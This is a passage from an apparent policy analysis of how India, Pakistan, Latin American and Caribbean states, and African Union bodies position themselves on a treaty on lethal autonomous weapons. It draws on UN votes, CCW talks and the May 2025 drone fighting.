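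She adds that India does accept treaties that treat all countries alike, and cites the bans on chemical and biological weapons as universal and verified. The Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, and India joined it anyway. Equal treatment seems to matter more to India than inspections do. If so, India would accept a ban on some autonomous weapons much more easily if it covered China on the same terms.

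India's grievance about exclusion has also weakened. Between 2016 and 2018 it joined three of the four main groups that coordinate export controls among supplier countries. In 2024 it abstained on a resolution about peaceful uses of technology and warned against "undue tinkering" with the existing balance between trade and non-proliferation. Countries still outside those groups have less reason to protect that balance. The old grievance therefore cannot be the main reason keeping India from a treaty on autonomous weapons, and its rivalry with China is a more likely one.

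### Pakistan's drafts on regional arms control

Pakistan regularly submits a draft resolution on conventional arms control "at the regional and subregional levels", and India votes against it. In 2025 the draft passed the First Committee by 171 to 1 and the full Assembly by 179 to 1, according to Reaching Critical Will. The totals do not show which country voted no, but India explained its vote that year and voted no in the years before and after. In November 2026 the committee approved a version moved by Pakistan and Belarus by 180 to 2, with India and Israel opposed, according to The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026). India denied any coordination with Israel and attributed its vote to national considerations, according to *India, Israel vote against Pak-backed UN resolution* (Mishra, 2026).

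India objects most to the idea of a regional balance. In its 2024 explanation, India called the preservation of a balance in defence capabilities within a region "both unrealistic and unacceptable", because a state's security concerns extend beyond its region. Pakistan sees a South Asian balance as a limit on Indian forces. For India, that would mean accepting parity with a smaller neighbour and facing two opponents with forces sized for one, since Pakistan's definition of the region leaves out China, which would remain free to arm.

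India also has procedural objections. In 2024 Pakistan's draft asked the Conference on Disarmament to work out principles for regional agreements, and India replied that the Conference exists to negotiate global ones. The 2026 draft gave the same task to the UN Disarmament Commission, a deliberative body. India's delegate, Anmol Sher Bedi, listed three sets of guidelines and recommendations that the Commission had already agreed by consensus, in 1993, 1999 and 2017, and suggested that the real aim might be "to keep the UN disarmament machinery busy".

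India is less isolated on this than the final totals suggest. In the 2025 committee vote on the second operative paragraph, where the 2024 draft had asked for those principles, 105 states voted yes, 3 voted no and 50 abstained, so just over a third of the states voting did not endorse it. India also does not oppose every regional proposal from Pakistan. Two other Pakistani drafts that year, on regional disarmament and on confidence-building measures, passed without a vote. Geo News' *Pakistan's arms-control agenda advances as UN body adopts four resolutions* presented the results as a diplomatic success for Pakistan, months after tensions with India had raised fears of nuclear war.

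These annual votes help to explain why India disliked the words "regional stability" in the first autonomous weapons draft. Most delegations probably read the phrase as a harmless expression of concern, but Indian diplomats have spent years resisting a Pakistani resolution built on regional balance, and the phrase could look to them like the same argument. India has not said so, but in both cases it refuses to let others measure its forces against Pakistan's alone.

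### AI in nuclear command

In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt resolution 80/23, on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. These are the sensors, networks and procedures that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the forces. In the first operative paragraph, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the Assembly demands that states maintain human control and oversight over these systems until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. The resolution also calls on states to publish national policies to that effect. It warns of dangers including operators who trust a machine's output too readily and leaders who have too little time to decide.

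India abstained on the resolution. Less than three months later, its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. Ballawar, a former associate of India's foreign ministry, argues that these positions are consistent. He says India shares the resolution's aim but thinks it neglects the security of nuclear-armed states outside the NPT, and wants rules to come from a process in which all of them agree.

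That is his interpretation, not an official explanation, but it fits India's usual behavior. In 2024 India supported the main objective of a broad nuclear disarmament resolution but abstained because the text referred to treaties it has not joined. The promise itself would not restrict India much. Its declared policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, so its leaders would be deciding on retaliation and would have less need for a machine's speed.

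The same promise could be harder for Pakistan. It has never adopted a policy of no first use, and it has developed short-range nuclear missiles to stop an Indian armoured advance. Commanders who fear losing such weapons in the first hours of a war have stronger reasons to want fast warning and orders. The published totals do not show whether Pakistan was among the 44 states that abstained. A vote for the resolution would be strong evidence that Pakistan was acting on principle, since the restraint would apply to weapons it depends on more heavily than India does.

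### Pakistan's case for a treaty

Pakistan called for a ban in May 2013, before any CCW meeting on the subject, when the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva discussed an expert report on "lethal autonomous robots". The United States was then carrying out drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas, and a court in Peshawar had just ruled them illegal. In March 2014 Pakistan led a Human Rights Council resolution asking states to ensure that their use of armed drones complied with international law. Its early interest in autonomous weapons thus came partly from its experience of drone strikes by an ally, the United States, rather than by India.

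Pakistan's diplomats argued in Geneva in 2014 that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a state to go to war, because it could attack without risking its own soldiers. The side without such weapons would suffer nearly all the deaths, which Pakistan described as one-sided killing. The argument applies to any unequal conflict, but it matters particularly in South Asia because Pakistan deters India partly by ensuring that many Indian soldiers would die in an invasion. If India could send machines instead, that deterrent would weaken, and Pakistan would have to rely even more on the threat of nuclear weapons.

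Pakistan has worked within the CCW throughout. Its ambassador in Geneva, Tehmina Janjua, presided over the 2016 Review Conference that set up the expert group, which an Indian ambassador chaired for its first two years. In 2023 Pakistan submitted its own proposal for a legal instrument, and later that year it told the First Committee that the group should develop international rules "through a new protocol spelling out prohibitions and regulations". This two-tier approach is more moderate than the ban Pakistan called for in 2013. Pradhan's 2025 paper still lists Pakistan, with Brazil and China, among some 30 states that want a complete prohibition, though by then Pakistan was asking for regulation as well.

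Pakistan and India therefore agree that the CCW is the right forum but disagree about what it should produce. They also differ over whether other bodies should work on the issue. Pakistan's delegate welcomed the 2023 resolution as a chance to hear from the wider UN membership and thought other disarmament bodies could complement the CCW. India called work in other bodies duplication.

Pakistan prefers the CCW partly because it refuses on principle to support important arms treaties negotiated outside the UN, the reason it gave for abstaining on the cluster munitions resolution. It also has a practical reason to want India included, since a treaty that Pakistan joined and India did not would restrict only Pakistan. The CCW's consensus rule, which many supporters of a treaty regard as the main obstacle, gives Pakistan some assurance that no protocol will be adopted without India's agreement,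 though India could still decline to ratify it.

### Drones in the fighting of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir that it described as militant camps, and the two countries fought until a ceasefire on 10 May. Both used drones on a large scale, the first time two nuclear-armed states had done so against each other.

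On 8 May Pakistan's military said it had brought down 25 Harops, Israeli-made loitering munitions, over several cities. India's defence ministry said its forces had hit air defence radars and disabled the system at Lahore. India then accused Pakistan of sending 300 to 400 drones against 36 places in a single night, probably to test Indian air defences, and identified some wreckage as Turkish. These figures all come from governments at war, and neither accepted the other's account.

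The Harop is a borderline case of the autonomous weapons that diplomats have been trying to define. It can home in on radar signals on its own, or an operator can watch through its camera and decide whether to attack. Public accounts do not establish which method India used. Under the expert group chair's September 2026 interpretation, a Harop sent to find any air defence radar near Lahore would probably count as a lethal autonomous weapons system if its attack would kill people, but the same drone under an operator's control would not.

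Pakistan used the episode as a warning. Its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council in September 2025 that, for the first time, one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another. His claim is correct if "autonomous" includes any munition capable of attacking by itself, but it lacks evidence if the word means that a machine chose the target.

India drew a mainly industrial lesson from the four days of fighting. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said on 12 May that the operation had proved the worth of Indian-made weapons in modern war. The Drone Federation India, an industry group, expected the country to spend up to $470 million on unmanned aircraft over the following one to two years, about three times the earlier rate. The fighting gave India one more reason to avoid binding limits.

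Each government could also find support for its older arguments in the war. Drones let both air forces probe and strike without losing pilots, which fits Pakistan's claim that such weapons make force easier to use. But the fighting stopped after four days, and an Indian planner could reply that drones allowed a limited exchange where manned aircraft or artillery would have done more damage. It is impossible to tell from one short war which view is right, because nobody knows what the two sides would have done without drones.

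The fighting also raises doubts about how much a treaty would help Pakistan. The limits that the Red Cross has proposed would still let autonomous weapons attack objects that are military by nature, including radars. Under those limits, the Harop strikes that India announced would have been lawful even if no operator had chosen the individual targets. Such a protocol would protect Pakistani civilians and soldiers from autonomous weapons that target people, but not the air defences that Pakistan needs to stop an Indian attack.

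### Does weakness explain Pakistan's position?

Pakistan's record on other weapons suggests that principle does not guide it, because it has opposed restraint that would hurt its own position. It keeps landmines because they help a smaller army hold a long border. Since 2009 it has also blocked talks in the Conference on Disarmament on a treaty to end the production of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in nuclear weapons. India has more of this material, and a halt would make that advantage permanent.

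India opposes a binding protocol on autonomous weapons but supports negotiating a treaty on fissile material. In 2024 it argued that a voluntary halt to fissile material production would not be enough, because a state could reverse it and nobody could verify it, and that only a treaty would create a lasting obligation. Supporters of a protocol on autonomous weapons make the same argument against voluntary principles. India and Pakistan each prefer binding law where it would restrain the other more.

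Weakness alone does not lead a country to support a treaty, however. Ukraine is fighting Russia, a larger and richer enemy, yet it abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in December 2024, as did the Baltic states, which also fear Russia. Autonomy can help a weaker army that is short of soldiers. Whether a weak state wants limits depends on who it expects to gain from the weapons, and Pakistan has assumed since 2013 that its opponents would gain.

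The assumption that Pakistan has little to lose from a treaty is weaker than it was. Pakistan now has armed drones, which it first used against militants in 2015, and its air force set up an AI centre in 2020. China supplied about 80 per cent of its arms imports between 2020 and 2024 and could also supply autonomous systems. Large numbers of cheap drones, such as those India accused Pakistan of launching in May 2025, let a country with a small budget wear down expensive defences. If autonomy makes such drones more effective, Pakistan will have something to lose from a treaty.

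Pakistan has kept asking for a treaty through 13 years, several changes of government and its own purchase of armed drones, which is the best evidence that more than immediate military advantage is involved. It has voted for references to human rights law that India rejects, although Pakistan's forces, like India's, fight insurgents at home. Supporting a treaty also brings Pakistan diplomatic credit with most of the developing world at India's expense, and has put no limits on its forces so far because there is no treaty to obey. Relative weakness explains the direction of Pakistan's policy better than principle does, but its experience of American drone strikes helps explain why it took up the issue so early, and the diplomatic rewards help explain why it has not dropped it.

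A draft protocol that limited the drones Pakistan itself uses would test Pakistan's support for binding limits. Pakistan would accept it only if India did, and India would first consider whether China had joined.

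## Why do Brazil and most of Latin America and the Caribbean want a treaty?

Nearly all governments in Latin America and the Caribbean have asked for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Few of them fear a stronger neighbour, which is part of why Pakistan wants limits. They agree less on which weapons the treaty should ban and where to negotiate it. Since 2024, Argentina and Paraguay have also differed from the rest of the region in several related votes.

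### Two declarations in 2023

Costa Rica, which has had no army since 1948, hosted the region's first conference on autonomous weapons in Belén, near San José, on 23 and 24 February 2023. Governments there adopted the Belén Communiqué. More than 30 states promised to work for the "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch reported in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. The states also called meaningful human control "paramount". Meaningful human control has no agreed definition, but it usually means that a person understands the weapon and its surroundings well enough, and limits its use tightly enough, to answer for the result.

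Sources differ on how many countries were involved. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* gives 29 participants, while Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* gives 33 states behind the communiqué, which would be every independent country in the region. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for limits on weapons, welcomed the text but acknowledged that it set no roadmap. The signatories did not choose between Geneva and New York or specify which weapons to prohibit, so joining committed a government to little.

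A month later, the leaders of 19 Latin American countries, Spain, Portugal and Andorra repeated the call at the Ibero-American Summit in Santo Domingo. The United Nations (2024) published their communiqué among governments' replies on autonomous weapons. Brazil, Mexico, Peru, Argentina, Paraguay, Cuba and Nicaragua all joined it.

The Caribbean Community (CARICOM), which has 15 full members, went into more detail. In Port of Spain on 6 September 2023, its governments declared that a treaty should prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and regulate the rest, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* (2023). The first kind is unpredictable or uncontrollable and can use force without meaningful human control. The second is any system "designed or employed to apply force against persons". The Red Cross also asks for this second ban, which would apply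 even to a reliable weapon aimed only at enemy soldiers.

CARICOM's crime and security agency hosted the conference, and its concerns were partly about policing. CARICOM (2023) warned that autonomous weapons could reach gangs, traffickers and terrorists, and asked for a treaty that dealt with law enforcement and border security. Sir Ronald Sanders, a Caribbean diplomat, told the conference that such weapons posed "a clear and present danger to the Caribbean".

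The CCW is poorly suited to these concerns. It covers armed conflict, including civil wars since a 2001 amendment, but not riots or sporadic violence, so a protocol attached to it might never apply to a police drone in Kingston. Many Caribbean states have also not joined the treaty, as InDepthNews' *Caribbean moving against killer robots* (2023) noted. CARICOM governments therefore encouraged work in the General Assembly but have since done little of it themselves. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists eight Latin American speakers, including Cuba, at the New York meeting that May, but no CARICOM member.

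### Brazil's case, and what it wants to protect

Brazil has worked for a treaty inside the CCW under three presidents. In 2018, under Michel Temer, it proposed a negotiating mandate together with Austria and Chile. In 2021, under Jair Bolsonaro, who was as close to Donald Trump as any leader in the region, it submitted elements of a binding instrument together with Chile and Mexico. Under Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, it has led the joint statements asking for negotiations.

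In its 2024 reply to the Secretary-General, Brazil said that international humanitarian law already implicitly requires meaningful human control (summarised in Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2024). An attacker has to tell civilians from soldiers, weigh the expected harm to civilians and judge whether the attack is necessary, and Brazil argues that nobody can do this without some control over the weapon. Australia replied to the same request that the law contains no express requirement of human control.

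Australia and Brazil read the same law and reached opposite conclusions about a central point. That is a good reason to write the rule down, although opponents can use Brazil's argument to say that an existing rule needs no treaty.

Brazil supports the two-tier approach. It also asked for technical standards, so that states would evaluate these weapons in the same way. In 2024 it wrote that states should explore "all avenues of negotiation" to get the best instrument with the most members. Since then it has led joint statements in which states ask for negotiations within the CCW, and in the 2026 version they promise to work for "a consensus outcome".

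Brazil wants a treaty that leaves room for civilian technology, for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and for its own arms industry, the largest in Latin America. The aircraft maker Embraer exports military transports and light attack planes. In 2022 it bought a stake in XMobots, a Brazilian company whose drones map farmland, spray crops and serve the armed forces. A rule covering every autonomous aircraft would affect all of that business, but one limited to the selection and attack of targets would affect little of it.

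Brazil's record on other weapons is consistent with this. Brazil, which has made cluster munitions, has not joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions. It has also declined the Additional Protocol that would give international nuclear inspectors wider access, partly to protect its uranium enrichment technology. Mexico has joined both. A two-tier treaty would let Brazilian companies keep making weapons in the second tier, and common standards could help them sell those weapons. Negotiating in the CCW also has a commercial advantage, because the United States, Israel and Türkiye, where competitors are based, would take part. Brazil has not given commercial reasons for its position, and it asked for a treaty before it had much of a drone industry. Commerce therefore probably explains the kind of treaty Brazil wants better than it explains why Brazil wants one.

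Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding CCW protocol in November 2026, according to JURIST. The conference instead extended the expert group's talks by two years.

### Mexico, Peru and the draft Protocol VI

Mexico takes a stricter line than Brazil. It called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2016, and it sponsored Austria's resolutions in New York a year before Brazil did. At Belén, according to Docherty and Wareham, Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago welcomed the possibility of action in the General Assembly or the Human Rights Council, where no single state has a veto. The drawback of that route is that the most powerful states may not join the resulting treaty, and Mexico has accepted this before. It ratified the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons within months and later chaired a meeting of its members, while Brazil signed but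 had not ratified by the end of 2025.

Cuba would go further than either by prohibiting the manufacture and possession of fully autonomous weapons as well as their use. It would also regulate semi-autonomous weapons, including drones. Chile proposes a narrower ban on systems that behave unpredictably or whose "decisions" nobody can explain, and recommends keeping autonomous weapons out of cities.

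Peru works mainly through the CCW. In 2022 it and 12 other countries proposed a sixth protocol to the convention. Eight of the 13 were Latin American: Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Uruguay. Chile, Colombia and the Dominican Republic joined later. Brazil and Mexico were not in the group, so the region had at least two treaty proposals in Geneva at once.

Andina's *Peru participates in conference on social, humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons* (2023) reported that Peru's delegates went to Belén seeking "urgent negotiation". In 2026 Peru proposed a two-year process aimed at a protocol, which would have given hesitant governments time to deliberate with a clear goal. The Review Conference adopted a two-year timetable but not the aim of a protocol.

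### Few wars, and a zone without nuclear weapons

Latin American states rarely fight one another, and the last war between two of them was a border conflict between Ecuador and Peru in 1995. Giving up a type of weapon is therefore a smaller sacrifice for their armies than it would be for India's. But peace doesn't explain which of these states support a treaty. Ecuador and Peru both proposed the sixth protocol. Venezuela and Guyana have an active territorial dispute, and both have supported limits, Venezuela as a sponsor of the 2025 resolution and Guyana through CARICOM. Argentina and Paraguay are among the doubters, although Argentina last fought a foreign state in 1982 and Paraguay in 1935, and neither faces a likely invasion.

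Military force used by countries outside the region may matter more. Colombia, Cuba and Venezuela first sponsored the annual resolution in the autumn of 2025, weeks after American forces began sinking boats in the Caribbean that Washington said carried drugs. All three governments condemned the attacks. The timing suggests a connection like the one between American drone strikes and Pakistan's early call for a ban. But the attacks can explain only the sponsorship, because Cuba had already asked for a treaty and Colombia already backed the draft protocol.

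The Treaty of Tlatelolco is the region's best precedent for binding limits on AI. Latin American states signed it in 1967, five years after the Cuban missile crisis, and made theirs the first inhabited region to ban nuclear weapons. Members may not make, test or acquire these weapons, or let anyone else station them on their territory. In a protocol to the treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members.

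The Treaty of Tlatelolco also solved a problem that the CCW still has, because it could start without Brazil and Argentina, which had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes, and let them join later. It was to take full effect only when every state in the region had ratified it and the outside powers had signed its protocols, but any country could waive that condition for itself and be bound at once. Mexico and others did so. Brazil and Chile ratified without the waiver, and Argentina did not ratify until 1994, when all three became bound. Cuba completed the zone in 2002.

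Regional diplomats still treat that history as part of a larger effort to eliminate nuclear weapons. A *Special declaration on nuclear disarmament* on the Argentine Foreign Ministry's website, which predates the present government, describes the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the NPT and the 2017 ban as steps towards that goal.

The comparison with Tlatelolco has limits. No Latin American state had nuclear weapons to give up in 1967, and inspectors can count uranium and plutonium. Armies already use weapons with autonomous functions, and a software update can let a remotely piloted drone choose its own targets. The leaders in Santo Domingo asked for a worldwide treaty rather than a regional zone, which would have restrained mainly themselves. Tlatelolco also can't explain why governments differ now, because all 33 states in the region belong to it, including Argentina and Paraguay.

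### Law and armed groups

Another explanation is a diplomatic tradition of relying on law for protection against stronger states. Argentina's foreign minister, Luis María Drago, made one of its classic statements in 1902, when he argued that European powers had no right to collect debts by force. Costa Rica and Panama, which have no armies, depend on such rules more than most countries. CARICOM's governments apply the same thinking to other weapons, and insisted in a 2025 disarmament statement that the ban on chemical and biological weapons "must remain absolute".

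Because of this tradition, the region's foreign ministries usually support a treaty, but politicians can overrule them. Argentina, Drago's home country, has become the clearest doubter. Brazil and Cuba also stay out of treaties that would restrict weapons they value, so a government that respects international law in general may still reject a particular limit.

Fear of armed groups is a more immediate reason. Criminal organisations in Mexico and armed groups in Colombia already drop explosives from commercial drones, and weapons that need no pilot could let them attack more often at less risk to themselves. A treaty would not bind these groups directly, but it could require states to secure their weapons stocks and control exports. Those rules would help against weapons diverted from armies but hardly at all against hobby drones with added software.

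Countries skeptical of a treaty share this fear. In a 2025 reply on military AI, Argentina listed the spread of autonomous systems to non-state actors among its main concerns, but also asked states to avoid "general or premature regulations". A government that fights armed groups may want autonomous weapons for its own forces, so the same threat can lead it to support or oppose binding limits.

### Argentina and Paraguay since 2024

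Argentina was still promoting the draft protocol in New York in November 2023. Javier Milei, who admires Trump and has centred his foreign policy on close ties with the United States and Israel, became president the next month, but Argentina's position on weapons took longer to change.

In May 2024 Argentina told the Secretary-General that it still wanted to preserve the distinction between prohibition and regulation, and cited the draft protocol as its own work. It added that any measures should "neither limit nor deny" a state's right to develop, buy or use autonomous technologies, and that effective regulation should include political declarations, codes of conduct and market rules. The contents list of the United Nations' *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2024) lists a joint reply from 14 supporters of the draft protocol. Argentina and Uruguay are not among them, and Uruguay's absence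 has no obvious political explanation.

Milei tightened his control of the foreign ministry that October, dismissing his foreign minister after Argentina voted at the UN against the American embargo on Cuba. Argentina's reply on military AI the following year did not mention a treaty. In it, Argentina praised AI for logistics, intelligence work, cyber defence and training, and noted that it had dissociated itself from the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement UN members adopted in 2024. It still called meaningful human control "an essential operational and normative condition". Because the reply concerned military AI as a whole, the omission of a treaty is weaker evidence of opposition than a statement against one would be.

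Argentina was one of nine states that voted against the December 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. The table lists other votes for which Paraguay's position is also known.

| Text | Argentina | Paraguay |
|---|---|---|
| Ibero-American call for a treaty, March 2023 | Joined | Joined |
| Autonomous weapons resolution, December 2024 | In favour or absent | In favour or absent |
| Nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, December 2025 | Against | Abstained |
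| Declaration on preventing pandemics, October 2026 | Against | Abstained |

Argentina belongs to the Latin American nuclear-free zone, but it joined Israel and the United States as the only states to vote against a similar zone for the Middle East. The same three were the only states to reject the non-binding pandemic declaration, which 153 countries supported, according to La Nación's *La Argentina rechazó una declaración de la ONU* (2026). In December 2024, the United States had not yet turned against the autonomous weapons resolution, so following Washington would not have meant opposing it.

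A change of government explains most of Argentina's shift, but not its worry about access to technology, since Brazil has a similar worry under a left-wing president. The explanation fits Paraguay less well, because the Colorado Party held the presidency both before and after Santiago Peña took office in August 2023. Peña has still drawn closer to Israel and the United States, and Paraguay sided with Washington against the UN's scientific panel on civilian AI.

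Ties to a great power give a government a reason to break with its neighbours, but so far only a few in the region have done so. Ecuador's Daniel Noboa and El Salvador's Nayib Bukele are also on good terms with Trump. Yet Ecuador co-sponsored the autonomous weapons resolution in the autumn of 2025, when the United States opposed the UN's text on military AI, and El Salvador spoke in all five thematic sessions of the New York consultations that May. Nicaragua, which is close to Russia, went from voting yes in 2023 to abstaining in 2024, but Cuba and Venezuela, which are also close to Russia, became sponsors.

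Argentina could return quickly, since its diplomats helped write the draft protocol. Its next presidential election is in October 2027, halfway through the two years the expert group has to produce an instrument.

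## Do African states follow the African Union's line?

The African Union has no agreed line on autonomous weapons for its members to follow. Its Peace and Security Council asked for a common African position on military AI in June 2024 and was still waiting for one in April 2026. The clearest African calls for a treaty have come from a conference of West African governments in Freetown and from the African Group in Geneva. Individual governments still vote much alike. In December 2023 Mali voted against the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons, and Madagascar, Niger and South Sudan abstained. A year later no African state voted against or abstained.

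### What African Union bodies have asked for

The African Union's Peace and Security Council, which has 15 member states and deals with conflicts and peace operations, held its first meeting on AI in June 2024. Most of the decisions in its *Communiqué* (2024) were tasks for the African Union Commission, the organisation's secretariat, and many were about using AI to warn of conflicts, help mediators and protect computer networks. The Council also told the Union's special rapporteur on international law and cyberspace to draft a common position on how humanitarian law governs AI in armed conflict. Separately, it asked the Commission for a broader position on AI, peace, democracy and development. The Council did not mention autonomous weapons.

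The African Union can agree on a common position when it wants to, as its Peace and Security Council did in January 2024 on how international law applies in cyberspace. In March 2025, ministers repeated the request for a common position on AI and proposed an African Charter on AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, by Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the Council. At that meeting, the head of the Commission, Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, named autonomous weapons as a threat (*Statement of H.E. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, Chairperson of the Commission*, 2025). Two weeks later, at a meeting on landmines, the Council stressed the importance of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) (*Communiqué of the 1271st Meeting of the Peace and Security Council*, 2025).

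By April 2026 the ministers were asking the Commission to "expedite the finalization" of the broader position, but did not mention the one on humanitarian law. In the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), they favoured AI rules in line with humanitarian law and "principles of meaningful human control", and worried about the "potential weaponization" of AI, but did not ask for a treaty on autonomous weapons. They said much more about Africa's control of its own technology, including an African fund for AI, more computing power and access to source code.

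In *From Optimism to AI Realism*, Dersso and Habu (2026) of Amani Africa welcomed the April meeting as a move away from early enthusiasm. They still thought the Council should give more attention to autonomous weapons, since drones have become weapons of choice in several African wars. Some members may not want this. Ethiopia chaired the April meeting, and its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, is the African Union's official champion for AI. His army has relied heavily on armed drones against rebels since 2021. There is no evidence that Ethiopia has delayed the common position, but a strict text on drones would need the agreement of governments that use them.

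African Union members agreed in the Peace and Security Council's founding protocol to accept and carry out its decisions, so the Council could in principle impose duties on them. On AI, it has given orders only to African Union officials and bodies. It "encourages" or "urges" governments to act, and they break no rule by ignoring it. The Continental AI Strategy, which African foreign ministers endorsed in July 2024, is not binding either. The Council describes it as a plan for using AI in development, building skills, attracting investment and reducing risks, and has asked governments to write matching national strategies.

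An African Charter on AI could be binding, because African Union charters are usually treaties, but it would probably take a long time to come into force. The African Union adopted a convention on cyber security and personal data in 2014, and it took nine years for enough states to ratify it for it to take effect.

The firmest African Union statement on weapons came from its human rights commission, which monitors the continent's main human rights treaty. In Resolution 473, adopted in March 2021, the commission called for meaningful human control over "any machine autonomy in the selection of human targets or the use of force", as quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Momentum towards a new legal framework*. The commission's resolutions carry weight as interpretations of the treaty, but they do not bind states.

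### West Africa's promise in Freetown

Sierra Leone has been the most active African government on autonomous weapons. It was the only African member of a group of ten states, most of them Latin American, that called for a treaty in joint statements, and it has co-sponsored Austria's resolutions at the UN General Assembly. On 17 and 18 April 2024 it hosted a conference on autonomous weapons for the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a trade and security bloc that then had 15 members. In his *Keynote Address*, Sierra Leone's president called it the first African regional gathering on the subject (Bio, 2024).

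In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference* (2024), government representatives promised to support "the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument" with prohibitions and regulations, and to work towards a common regional position. An interview in Global Issues' *Unregulated Autonomous Weapons Systems Pose Risk to Africa* (2024) described this as support for prohibiting autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. The promises were less specific. The representatives cited the UN Secretary-General's call for such a ban, but did not say which weapons they would prohibit or whether states should negotiate in Geneva or New York.

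The representatives' reasons came from West Africa's experience with smuggled guns. They blamed weak international regulation of the arms trade for worsening the region's conflicts, and feared that autonomous weapons would become easy to copy and sell to criminals, terrorists and other armed groups. Sierra Leone's civil war, which ended in 2002, had shown the harm smuggled weapons could do. The representatives also wanted poorer countries to share in the benefits of AI, and warned that its unequal development would deepen existing inequalities.

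The communiqué is a political promise and creates no legal duty. ECOWAS members have turned such a promise into law before, replacing their voluntary 1998 moratorium on trading and making small arms with a binding convention in 2006.

The Freetown communiqué does not name the governments that took part, so it is uncertain which ones backed it. Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger had announced three months earlier that they were leaving ECOWAS, and they left in January 2025. A common West African position will therefore not cover three governments fighting some of the region's worst wars.

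### The African Group in Geneva and New York

In Geneva, the African Group asked the CCW expert group in 2021 for a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations to ensure meaningful human control, and it asked for one again in March 2026. The CCW parties it speaks for include Mali, Niger and Burundi. Unless they dissociated themselves from these requests, these three governments have formally supported a demand that goes much further than some General Assembly texts they voted against.

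In New York, the African Group took up autonomous weapons later and has been more cautious. Its speech in the First Committee's 2022 debate on conventional weapons did not mention them (Bandiya, 2022, *Statement on Behalf of the African Group*). Its 2025 speech, given by Guinea-Bissau's ambassador, included one paragraph on them. The speech stressed "the centrality of human responsibility" and recalled the Secretary-General's call for a treaty by 2026, but did not say that the group wanted one (Sane, 2025, *Statement on Behalf of the African Group*).

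This was probably not a considered refusal. The speech's cover page is still dated October 2024, and Sane welcomed conferences from the summer of that year as if they were the latest. The group seems to have reused most of the previous year's text. The group also aligned itself with the Non-Aligned Movement, which has called for a treaty for years.

Still, the African Group does ask for treaties in New York when it cares enough about an issue. In *African Group Statement by H.E. Ambassador Samba Sane at the First Committee*, Sane (2025) called for a binding instrument to prevent an arms race in outer space, but on AI and autonomous weapons he asked only that human control and accountability remain central. He also announced the group's three draft resolutions for that year, on Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone, the UN's regional disarmament centre and the dumping of radioactive waste.

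A group statement does not bind members when they vote. African states disagree even on the resolution on illegal small arms that Nigeria presents each year for ECOWAS. Algeria, Djibouti, Egypt, Kenya, Libya, Somalia and Sudan abstained on one of its preamble paragraphs in 2025, according to the United Nations voting list. In November 2026 Zambia abstained on the AI governance draft.

The African Group's chair changes every month, so its spokesman does not always share the majority's view. In April 2026, Mali's ambassador spoke for the group at the UN Disarmament Commission (Konfourou, 2026, *Statement Delivered on Behalf of the African Group*).

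### South Africa's experience of giving up weapons

South Africa wants negotiations on autonomous weapons and wants them to stay in the CCW, as its delegate said in Geneva in September 2026. It has done less in New York, where it sponsored none of the drafts from 2023 to 2025. At the New York consultations in May 2025 it spoke once, on humanitarian questions, according to Reaching Critical Will's list of speakers.

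South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. The apartheid government made six in secret, dismantled them as white rule was ending, and joined the NPT in 1991. Since 1994, South African governments have used that record to press nuclear-armed countries to disarm. South Africa leads a yearly resolution on the ethics of nuclear weapons, which passed the UN General Assembly's First Committee in 2025 by 127 votes to 39, with 10 abstentions. Members of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons chose South Africa to preside over their first review conference.

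In 2025 its delegation told the First Committee that it was "unjustifiable" for countries that had renounced nuclear weapons to suffer the consequences of their use, as quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. This argument about fairness between countries that have a weapon and countries that do not applies equally to autonomous weapons, which a few countries make but which may be used against others.

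South Africa combines disarmament with a strong defence of peaceful technology, and holds that a treaty has to restrict the weapon while leaving the underlying technology open to everyone. It kept the highly enriched uranium from its dismantled bombs, used some of it to make medical isotopes and refused American requests to hand over the rest. *Statement on Behalf of the African Group* (Lawal, 2026) likewise defends African governments' "inalienable right" to take part in civilian nuclear work without discrimination. The CCW's eleven guiding principles of 2019 contain a similar safeguard, that measures on autonomous weapons should not hamper access to peaceful uses of the technology.

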